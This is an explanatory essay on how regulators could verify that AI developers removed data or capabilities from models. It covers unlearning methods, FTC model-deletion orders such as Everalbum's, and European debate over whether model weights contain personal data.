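# How regulators could verify that an AI developer removed data or capabilities

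## What removal means and who asks for it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if certain data or knowledge had never been in its training. Someone outside the company that built the model, typically a regulator or an evaluator working for one, then has to check whether the removal happened, usually without having watched it. The demand for these checks comes from privacy law, which lets people ask companies to erase their data, and from worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Research on unlearning has grown quickly. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 810 papers up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

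A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training starts from random values. The computer takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the right answers (for a language model, the word that comes next), and works out which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error. It shifts every weight slightly, then moves on to the next batch. Each update builds on the weights left by earlier updates, so an early example slightly affects everything after it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that no efficient method exists for calculating what one example contributed, so nobody can simply subtract it afterwards. The developer can return to the weights from before the example only if it saved a copy.

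A model's finished weights are stored in a separate file, and the model does not look anything up in the training data when it produces an answer. Deleting a document from storage therefore leaves the weights unchanged. A given fact or document also has no location in the model where someone could find and delete it, as they could with a database entry. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues warn against applying the everyday sense of "delete" to models.

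### Five claims under one word

People use "removal" for at least five claims: the developer deleted the stored data, the data no longer influences the weights, the model cannot reproduce the data, the model lacks some capability, or something blocks the output. An invented case helps distinguish them. Ines Moreau once posted on a patients' forum. The page gives her name, her street in Lyon and her phone number, and says she has epilepsy. A developer copied the page into a chatbot's training data.

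Ines complains, and the developer deletes the page from its servers. It can truthfully tell her so, but the model's weights haven't changed. If the model had memorised the page (retained it closely enough to reproduce it), the chatbot can still give out her number. A developer might also do the opposite, training a new model without her page but leaving the page in an archive, from which the next training run could pick it up again.

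Her page has no influence on that new model's weights, because it played no part in producing them. But the model may still be able to produce her phone number. Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has learned from many other phone numbers may generate a particular one even after its developer removed every document containing it. This is unlikely for a single number, but much more likely for anything with a recognisable pattern. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data held no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he appears, yet the model can draw something very like him.

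A model learns mostly general patterns from its training data and memorises only some of the texts. It may well not have memorised Ines's page. In that case no prompt would reproduce the page, and the developer could have said so on the day she complained, without removing anything. The page would still have slightly changed the model's weights, and membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in the training data, might still detect it.

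A capability is broader than any single record. Suppose the chatbot is good at guessing people's illnesses from their age, address and habits. Bogen and colleagues describe such a case, in which a developer retrains a model without one person's data, but a user types in some public facts about her and the model infers her health from what it learned about similar people. The chatbot could infer Ines's epilepsy in the same way, even after her page is gone from storage and from the weights and it can no longer recite the page. A different model might recite her page word for word but be bad at guessing anyone's diagnosis.

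Finally, the developer can add an output filter that withholds any chatbot answer containing her name and number. This leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter also obtains whatever it memorised. The filter may also have to contain her details to recognise them, in which case the developer would be storing the data it promised to delete.

Which kind of removal Ines should want depends on her complaint. If she objects that nobody asked for her consent, taking her page out of the training data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about her from data other people agreed to share. If strangers keep phoning her, a working filter would probably help her more than an expensive retraining. A regulator has to decide which kind of removal to verify before choosing a test, because evidence for one claim can be useless for another.

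### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the data whose influence a developer is supposed to remove from a model. Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model without that data. In the simplest version, the developer discards the old weights and trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data. This is easy to understand and ensures that the forget set has no influence on the new model, but it is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and the developer would have to retrain again for the next request. Developers can handle many requests in one run, but the people who made them then have to wait.

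Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation than full retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. It adds each shard's data in slices, saving a copy of the model's weights before each new slice. The system answers a question by combining the models' outputs in a vote. If Ines's page is in the thirtieth slice of the seventh shard, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that slice and retrains only the seventh model from there, without her page. The guarantee is as strong as that of full retraining, because the other models were never trained on her page.

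The savings depend heavily on the task and on where the records to be removed lie in the data. For a single request, the best possible speed-up is S(R+1)/2, where S is the number of shards and R the number of slices in each. With the 20 shards and 50 slices that the researchers used, removing a record from a last slice would be 510 times faster than full retraining. Real requests are spread throughout the data, so the speed-ups are smaller. Handling eight requests on a set of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and handling 18 on photographs of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses) dropped by 19.45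 points because each small model had learned from too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, not the data used to train the starting model.

Work on this approach continues, for example in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), which concerns image classifiers. The approach is less useful for chatbots because a developer has to build the shards in from the start. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of an existing model that nobody can convert. For most models a regulator would care about today, exact unlearning means retraining in full.

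Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights to imitate the result of retraining, with less computation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, divides these techniques by what they try to match. Some try to match the retrained model's weights. One such method estimates how strongly the forget set influenced each weight and applies a correction to reverse that influence; others add carefully measured random noise to hide what remains. Other techniques try to match only behaviour, so that the model responds to questions about the forget set roughly as a retrained model would. A model can do this even if its weights are very different from the retrained model's. Most approximate methods with a mathematical guarantee were developed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and cannot easily be applied to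 models that write text.

The same standard applies to both approaches. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) states it in its usual form, which is that the distribution of models the unlearning method produces should be close to the distribution that retraining without the forget set would produce. Two numbers, epsilon and delta, express how close the two distributions are, and when both numbers are zero the unlearning is exact.

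The word "distribution" is needed because training involves chance. Batches of training data are drawn at random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparing the weights of an unlearned model with those of one retrained model therefore can't show whether the unlearning worked. The test is whether the two procedures, each run many times, would produce similar collections of models.

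This definition is sensible but hard for an auditor to apply, because an auditor usually has only one model to examine. Models trained on the same data can have different weights, and a change in the data doesn't necessarily change the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the training procedure, since the guarantee follows if the developer carried out the algorithm correctly. But they assume an honest service provider, which a regulator checking the developer's claim cannot do. Measuring the two distributions for a large model would also take too much computation, so researchers use substitutes such as the model's accuracy or its resistance to privacy attacks.

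Retraining also depends on a complete forget set. For Ines, that would include the forum page, but perhaps also a reply that quoted it, a copy on an archive site, and a group photograph with her in the background. Developers rarely organise training data by the person it concerns, and the tools for finding every instance make mistakes. If the forget set missed some of her data, the developer could retrain flawlessly and meet the definition, but the new model would still be trained on what was missed.

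### The parties and their demands

Any verification involves three parties. The requester wants something removed, and may be a private person, an authority or a safety body. The developer holds the model and says it has complied. The auditor has to decide whether it has. Who chooses the tests matters a good deal, because a model can pass one check for unlearning and fail another, and Xue and colleagues warn that a developer could show only the favorable results.

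The older source of demand is privacy law, chiefly Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives a person the right to obtain from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" (EUR-Lex, 2016). A person can invoke the right when the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose, when they withdraw consent and no other legal ground exists, when they object and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds, or when the controller processed the data unlawfully. The right also covers data that another law requires the controller to erase and data that online services collected from children. It does not apply where the controller needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, certain archiving and research,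 or legal claims.

Article 17 does not mention models or weights. Many computer scientists have assumed that it covers them, and lawyers still disagree. Article 24 is at least as important for verification. It requires the controller to take measures "to be able to demonstrate" that its processing complies with the regulation, so on paper the developer has to produce the evidence.

The EU is now debating changes that would write some of the five claims into law. The European Commission has proposed that a developer who finds sensitive data, including health data such as Ines's diagnosis, in a training set or a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead keep the data from being used to produce outputs or from reaching third parties, according to the draft wording reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026). The Commission's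 main example of disproportionate effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is memorised data whose removal would require re-engineering the model. That could easily be the normal case for a large language model, and a duty to change the weights would then become, in practice, a duty to block outputs.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The member states' text would also let developers rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to train on personal data. *AI*, by the privacy group noyb, criticises this as a near-total licence but acknowledges that the text refers to the existing right to object. If the text passes, fewer people could request erasure on the ground that their data was processed unlawfully,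 and more would have to base their requests on an objection to the processing.

The newer demand is for removing hazardous capabilities. Marino and colleagues explain that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to mitigate it. Developers have also made their own commitments. For example, OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework counted a model as high-risk if it gave someone with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

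Someone who wants a capability removed can seldom identify a specific document to delete. A developer can leave the structure of the smallpox virus out of the training data, but a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from school chemistry, and hardly anyone would want a model without school chemistry. A user can also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt for the model to reason from. The retraining standard is of little use without a clear forget set, so an auditor has to assess what the model can help a person do.

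### Black-box and white-box access

What an auditor can verify depends on how much access the developer gives it. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect the weights and internal computations, and usually train the model further. Xue and colleagues similarly divide verification methods into those that use the model's responses as evidence and those that examine its weights or quantities derived from them.

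An auditor with black-box access might ask the chatbot for Ines's phone number in a hundred ways and get a refusal each time. The refusals would look the same whether the developer had retrained the model or installed a filter the previous evening. With white-box access, the auditor can run the model without the filter and try again. To learn how the weights were produced, the auditor would also need trustworthy records of the training, and only an inspection of the developer's storage could show whether the forum page is still on a server.

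## Orders to destroy models: Everalbum and later cases

A model deletion order is a regulator's order to destroy a model built on unlawfully obtained data. American lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making a wrongdoer hand over ill-gotten gains. Such an order requires the regulator to find out whether the model is gone, but it seems to avoid the main difficulty with approximate unlearning, because a destroyed model leaves no adjusted weights to examine. The best-documented case involves Everalbum, a Californian company that settled in 2021 with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency.

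### What Everalbum had to destroy

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos and videos. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that from July 2018 to April 2019 the company told users it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on. According to the complaint, it was already on for everyone outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU, and those users could not turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

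Meanwhile, between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with faces from public collections to create four datasets for developing facial recognition. It used the technology built from one of these datasets in the app's facial recognition feature and in services it sold to other businesses. Those businesses paid for technology developed from the photos but never received the photos themselves, so an order to delete only the photos would have left Everalbum with most of the benefit.

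The FTC made its order final in May 2021. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers that describe a face so that software can compare it with others) of anyone who had not expressly consented to them. It had the same 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product", which the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. The definition sets no minimum share for that information, so read literally it covers a model trained on a million public photographs and one picture from the app.

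As proof that the models were gone, Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, "sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming such deletion or destruction". It had to give similar statements for the photos and embeddings, and a sworn compliance report after a year. For ten years it also had to create "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance with each provision of this Order", and to keep each record for five years. The FTC could demand more sworn reports and inspect records at ten days' notice, interview anyone at the company who agreed to it, and send investigators posing as customers. These terms are fairly broad, but they did not require a technical test of any model, or even a list of the models Everalbum had.

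### The proof the FTC received

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, asked the FTC to publish the compliance report so that people could read it without filing a freedom of information request. The FTC (2021) agreed because of the public interest in the deletions. Everalbum had renamed itself Paravision by the time the report was due. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the report on 5 May 2022.

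Paravision's compliance report is ten pages long and covers the deletions in one sentence. Paravision wrote that it had submitted statements on time "confirming it deleted the data required under" the order's three deletion clauses. The third clause concerns models rather than data, but this is probably just loose drafting. Paravision did not name the models, say how many there were or explain how it had destroyed them. It attached more than thirty forms on which individuals acknowledged receiving a copy of the order. The earlier deletion statements may contain more detail, but the FTC had promised to publish only the compliance report.

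Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) treats Everalbum's report as a demonstration that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The report shows only that the chief executive, Aley, swore to the destruction. This is still some evidence, because Aley took a personal risk by signing under penalty of perjury. Everalbum also risked fines. The FTC could not fine it for the original deception, because the law does not allow civil penalties for a first offence of this kind, but each violation of the final order could cost up to $43,280. Whether that sum would deter a company with a valuable model depends on how many violations the FTC could count.

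Paravision may also have had little reason to lie. It told the trade publication Biometric Update that it had already released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used no data from Ever's users. If so, the order mostly made it destroy models it had replaced. A company whose only product was at stake would be more tempted to keep a copy. Paravision also swore in the compliance report that none of the technology it sold had been trained on data from the app, but it described no test of this, and outside readers have no way to check it.

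The company's own engineers are best placed to contradict such a statement. The order helps a little, because every manager, and every employee with managerial responsibility for the matter, had to receive a copy and so would know what was supposed to be deleted. But it offers no reward or protection to an employee who reports a surviving model, and the FTC has to find someone willing to be interviewed. In two later cases the first warning came from the press. A *New York Times* article led to the FTC's investigation of the dating site OkCupid, and Korean news reports led to the inquiry that ended with the Alipay order. Journalists might well notice one company sending data to another, but they are much less likely to notice a model file that should no longer exist.

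### Other orders and a voluntary deletion

The law firm Weil (2021) pointed out that before Everalbum, the FTC had usually let companies keep algorithms built from improperly obtained data, even when it made them delete the data. An exception was its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* covers "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from that data, and gives the company ten days to destroy them. It is also stricter than the Everalbum order because it required Cambridge Analytica to provide a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, with addresses and phone numbers, and to hand over computer equipment and passwords, so far as these held information about its role and assets.

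Little of the company was left to comply. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute. The agency reached separate settlements with Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app. These also required them to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it (FTC opinion, 2019). One reason to bind individuals as well as the company is that they can still give a sworn statement if the company shuts down.

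In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to an order that Mintz counts among those requiring the deletion of algorithms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022) asked a federal judge in California to enter the order along with a civil penalty, which Everalbum did not have to pay. A company that breaches a court order also risks being held in contempt.

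The Everalbum case was about how the company got its training data, but the FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended the remedy to a system's effects on the people it was used on. The FTC's main complaint was that Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable safeguards, so that staff wrongly treated customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos involved and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

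In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), fined Kakao Pay and Apple and ordered Alipay, a company in Singapore, to destroy a model it had built for Apple. The model scored how likely each customer was to have enough money to pay for App Store purchases. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent Alipay its users' data three times between April and July 2018 to help build the model, without the users' consent. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, eventually on about 40 million people, most of whom had not registered Kakao Pay with Apple. The PIPC did not say in its announcement whether Alipay would have to prove that it had destroyed the model. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay, but that case concerned whether users had consented,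 not whether Alipay had destroyed the model.

The FTC has become less keen on ordering deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He spoke on 30 March 2026, the day the agency announced its settlement with OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require any deletion.

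The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so the company was under no order of its own, but it deleted the photos anyway. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), and nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The evidence about the models is therefore thinner than in Everalbum's case. Reuters saw a document certifying that the data had been deleted, but for the models it had only Trahan's office's account of what Clarifai had said.

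### What can survive a deletion

Model weights are easy to copy, and developers save copies during training, back up their servers and keep old versions for comparison. Alipay kept updating its scoring model with incoming data, so it may have had many versions to find. A company can miss some copies in good faith, and its chief executive, relying on what the engineers reported, might then sign a false statement without knowing it.

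An inspector who finds a surviving copy has proved a breach, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence of compliance, since a copy could be on a drive the inspector didn't search. A list of hashes, short codes calculated from the contents of each weights file before deletion, would help an inspector search a company's servers for exact duplicates. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the list would be better at finding copies left by mistake than copies deliberately altered to avoid detection.

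The Everalbum order let the company keep material that a government agency requested or that a court needed as evidence, provided its sworn statement described what it was keeping and why. Once the obligation to keep the material ended, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted that material too.

Models derived from the deleted one are a harder problem. If Everalbum had started training a new model from the old one's weights, the new model would have kept some of what the old one had learned from users' photos, and the order's definition would almost certainly cover it. But if Everalbum had used the old model to label the faces in a public collection, then trained a new model on those labels, the new model would have learned from the users' photos only indirectly, without processing any of them. The order's definition depends on whether the developer used biometric information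 from Ever's users, so the company's lawyers could argue that it didn't cover this model. The Rite Aid wording, which covers anything "derived" from the photos in whole or in part, seems to fit such a model better.

Either way, the FTC would need to know which weights the company started from to make the new model, what data it used and where the labels came from. The record-keeping clause might cover this, but the company is the first to decide which records are "necessary". Deletion can also destroy evidence. An auditor would want to compare a suspicious model with the old one to show that one descends from the other, and would need some of the departed users' photos to test whether a model had trained on them. Everalbum had to destroy both the old model and the photos. The FTC could have used the exception for material that an agency requests to have sealed copies of both kept for such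 tests, but this would have meant keeping the photos that people had asked the company to delete.

Partners may hold models as well. The Everalbum order binds the company, its staff and anyone notified of the order who is "in active concert or participation" with them. A business customer that had installed an old version on its own servers would not obviously be covered, and Everalbum did not have to tell the FTC who its customers were. Cambridge Analytica's sworn list of recipients would at least have shown investigators where to look. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had not shared the OkCupid data with third parties, but this leaves open whether it had shared the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the models persist through licences or derived models. If a developer has published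 a model's weights, no order against the developer can recover the copies others have downloaded.

### Whether to destroy the whole model

Despite these gaps, total deletion is easier to check than partial removal. The regulator needs to know which models used the dataset and whether those models still exist, but it doesn't have to trace one person's data through the training set and the weights. Investigators can look into this with ordinary methods, such as searching servers, reading logs and asking customers whether the product has stopped working. After a partial removal, the product keeps working, and someone has to judge what its weights still retain.

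Deletion may also deter other companies. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) likewise wanted the agency to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" by unlawfully collecting images of people's faces. Without a deletion order, a company that could not be fined for a first offence might lose only the photos, which it would hardly need after training.

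The objection to these orders is that they can be wildly disproportionate for a large general model. The systems at Everalbum, Rite Aid and Alipay each did one job, and Alipay's whole model had been built on the unlawful data. A chatbot learns from text by an enormous number of people and does thousands of unrelated jobs. If a regulator applied Everalbum's "in whole or in part" definition to the chatbot from the earlier example, Ines Moreau's single forum page would be enough to require its destruction, and everyone who used it would lose it. Meador's principle that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem" applies here, although he was not discussing chatbots. The problem in this example is that strangers are phoning Ines, and destroying a whole chatbot to stop them would be very expensive.

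This objection is strong when the unlawful data is a tiny part of the training set, but weaker when a developer has knowingly taken a large amount of data. A rule that spares models for being big and useful would reward developers for building them quickly and settling later. A regulator could compromise by letting the developer keep the old model running until it has trained a replacement without the data, which is roughly what Paravision said it had done voluntarily. Users would lose nothing in the meantime, but the regulator would have to verify what went into the replacement, which is much less simple than ordering total deletion.

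## Whether model weights contain personal data: the Hamburg paper and the replies

The FTC could make Everalbum destroy its models because the order named models as well as photos. The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers only personal data, which the regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a chatbot's weights contain personal data, Ines Moreau can ask the developer to remove her data from them, and a regulator may have to check that it did. If they don't, her right covers only the stored training files and the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the developer has no duty under Article 17 to change the weights.

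Denmark's data protection authority took the second view in October 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which draws on personal data without containing any. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) argued for the same conclusion much more fully in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*.

### The Hamburg argument

The paper first separates the language model from the product built around it, and its argument concerns only the model. Besides the model, a chatbot has a user interface, filters, and often a search tool or database that adds text to the user's question before the model processes it. If a chatbot prints Ines's phone number, it may have fetched the number from a website.

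Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of several tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI's software for GPT-3 splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) into eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. Each token has a number, which the model converts into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token in relation to all the others. The same tokens appear in unrelated words. "Gel" can also begin "gelb" (yellow), and "ogen" ends "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data").

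The HmbBfDI concludes that the model does not contain the name Mia Müller. The model has only learned that in some contexts "ller" is more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). In the authority's view, training turns texts about individuals into general patterns like this, and the model composes every answer anew instead of retrieving a stored one. The paper also responds to the objection that an encrypted file looks just as meaningless but still contains its data. It argues that encryption matches each original text to exactly one encrypted text, so the right key restores everything, whereas no key can restore a training set from a model.

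The legal step relies on earlier rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice treated IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and coded records of people's advertising preferences as personal data. According to the HmbBfDI, all of these serve to point to a particular person or to something about that person. A fragment like "Mü" does not, and neither does the statistical relationship between two fragments. The authority concludes that the information in a model doesn't "relate" to anyone, and that the tools somebody might have for identifying people are irrelevant.

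The paper also argues that even if attackers can extract personal information from a model, its weights may still not count as personal data. The HmbBfDI accepts that attackers have made models reproduce training data, especially models that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). But it points out that an output can match a real text by coincidence, and that attackers need expertise, time and the original training data to confirm a match. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI doubts that these attacks meet that test, and suggests that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany.

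It follows that a company can keep a language model on its server without processing personal data, and that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model. A developer that unlawfully trained on personal data has still broken the law, but this doesn't affect whether another company may use the model. Ines could therefore complain about the training and the chatbot's answers, but she couldn't require anyone to retrain the model.

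### What memorisation shows

The argument from tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, one or two for each letter, and no single letter reveals anything about her. The file still contains her name because a computer can recover it from the numbers and their order. The question for a model is likewise whether someone can recover the information from the weights, however the model represents it.

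The paper's example of "Mü" and "ller" makes this look less likely than it is, because a language model predicts each token from all the text before it. Suppose the software splits the last nine digits of Ines's phone number into three three-digit tokens. A model that has never processed her number has about a one in 1,000 chance of picking each token correctly, so about one in a billion for all three. A model that has memorised her forum page might give each correct token a probability of 95% after a prompt with her name and street. It would then produce all nine digits about 86% of the time. Both models have the same token vocabulary, so the difference is entirely in their weights, and it is hard to describe that difference without saying that one model contains her phone number.

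Coincidence is a poor explanation for nine correct digits, though it is a good one for a short or guessable output, such as a common illness next to a common name. The comparison with encryption doesn't help much either, because it shows only that nobody can recover the whole training set, and Ines is concerned with just one page of it.

Researchers have extracted personal details from language models. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2021 work both the Hamburg authority and its critics cite, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output names, phone numbers and email addresses, including some that appeared in only one training document. They used the original model, not a fine-tuned one. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to output passages of its training data instead, and about $200 of queries produced thousands of them. The Hamburg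 authority objected that this sum leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text.

That objection is reasonable for a study that has to prove memorisation in bulk. It is weaker for Ines, who can recognise her own phone number without seeing the training data. She would only have to check that the chatbot hadn't looked it up online. Someone who wants to phone her can test the number by calling it.

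Still, a model memorises only some of its training texts, and the Hamburg paper's description of general patterns may be about right for the rest. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some models contain some people's data, which is roughly the position Europe's regulators jointly adopted.

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December. It wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if the weights look nothing like the original data, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. The national authorities,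 including Hamburg's, are supposed to take "utmost account" of the opinion.

A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, with little or no querying, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Both must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to give out information about people in its training data, or to mimic a particular person's voice, automatically fails this test.

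The EDPB says that measures such as output filters may make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but do nothing to prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model. A regulator can expect tougher testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The board didn't put a number on "insignificant", so developers have little certainty about how regulators will use their wide discretion.

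The EDPB was more specific about evidence. It said the developer should be able to show how it chose its sources and which ones it excluded, how it filtered out personal data before training, and whether it used protective methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the weights. The regulator should look for code reviews and audits confirming that the developer did this, and ask who tested the model, when, how thoroughly and with what results. The tests could include attempts to reproduce training text, reconstruct records from the weights, and infer whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). The EDPB also suggested comparing the amount of training data with the number of weights.

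None of these items is conclusive. The EDPB points out that resisting a well-known attack shows only that a model resists that attack. But because the developer has to demonstrate compliance, a regulator can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rules without extracting anything from the model, if it can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures. This is probably the most useful part of the opinion for enforcement, because a small authority can assess sparse documentation much more easily than it can attack a large model.

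If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the original breach should not affect later use. The Hamburg paper reaches this result, but the developer has to demonstrate anonymity for each model, and the EDPB warns that merely asserting it isn't enough. For a breach, a regulator can impose a fine or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, and the measure is proportionate, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model itself. It may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. European regulators can therefore order something close to the model deletion the FTC required of Everalbum, but subject to an explicit proportionality test that the FTC's order lacked.

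### Personal data for whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, which is likely to affect arguments over whether models contain personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

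The court accepted that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can do to identify people. It still ruled that the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, which were then personal data for the SRB, even if they were later anonymous for Deloitte.

A model could be in the same position. Its developer has the weights, usually the training data, and engineers who know how to attack it. A customer who can only send queries through the developer's filters has far fewer means. The weights might be personal data for the developer but not for the customer. This would give companies that only use models some of what the Hamburg paper offered them, but it wouldn't help the developer, the company Ines is asking to erase her data.

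The national regulators have since worked the ruling into the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft they adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, a company that processes information on another's behalf has to judge whether it is personal from the other's perspective. For instance, a cloud provider that hosts weights for a developer couldn't call them anonymous just because its own staff didn't know how to extract personal data from them. Data is also personal for an organisation that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify people from it. A developer planning to publish its weights would therefore have to consider whether anyone who might download them could identify people from them.

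The draft also undermines the Hamburg reading of "relate". According to the EDPB, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, even if revealing the link takes some processing. The board bases this partly on the Court of Justice's ruling on exam answers. The Hamburg authority had cited the same ruling to support its much narrower idea of a targeted association. The court has not yet applied either reading to a language model.

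The part of the draft most relevant to AI models concerns inference. The EDPB treats a model as data that represents correlations in the original information, and notes that a user can prompt it with known facts about someone to obtain new ones. Such an inference counts against anonymity only if it is about one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. An assessor can test the last condition by comparing a version made from the full dataset with one made without that person's records. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from what the data shows about people in general.

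This test is close to the retraining standard for machine unlearning, and it gives sensible results for Ines's problems. If the chatbot guesses her epilepsy from her age and habits, and a version trained without her page would do the same, the guess doesn't make the model personal data. The answer naming her as epileptic is still personal data, and she can complain about it. If only the version trained on her page can produce her phone number, the model fails the test.

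The fallback argument about effort and legality also looks weaker under the draft. An organisation that lacks the skill to carry out an attack may be able to hire someone who has it, and the EDPB counts that as a means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB presumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence to the contrary, but its list of possible attackers includes cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. It also expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. That is a safe prediction given what AI agents can do in late 2026, and an argument about disproportionate effort from July 2024 is probably less convincing now.

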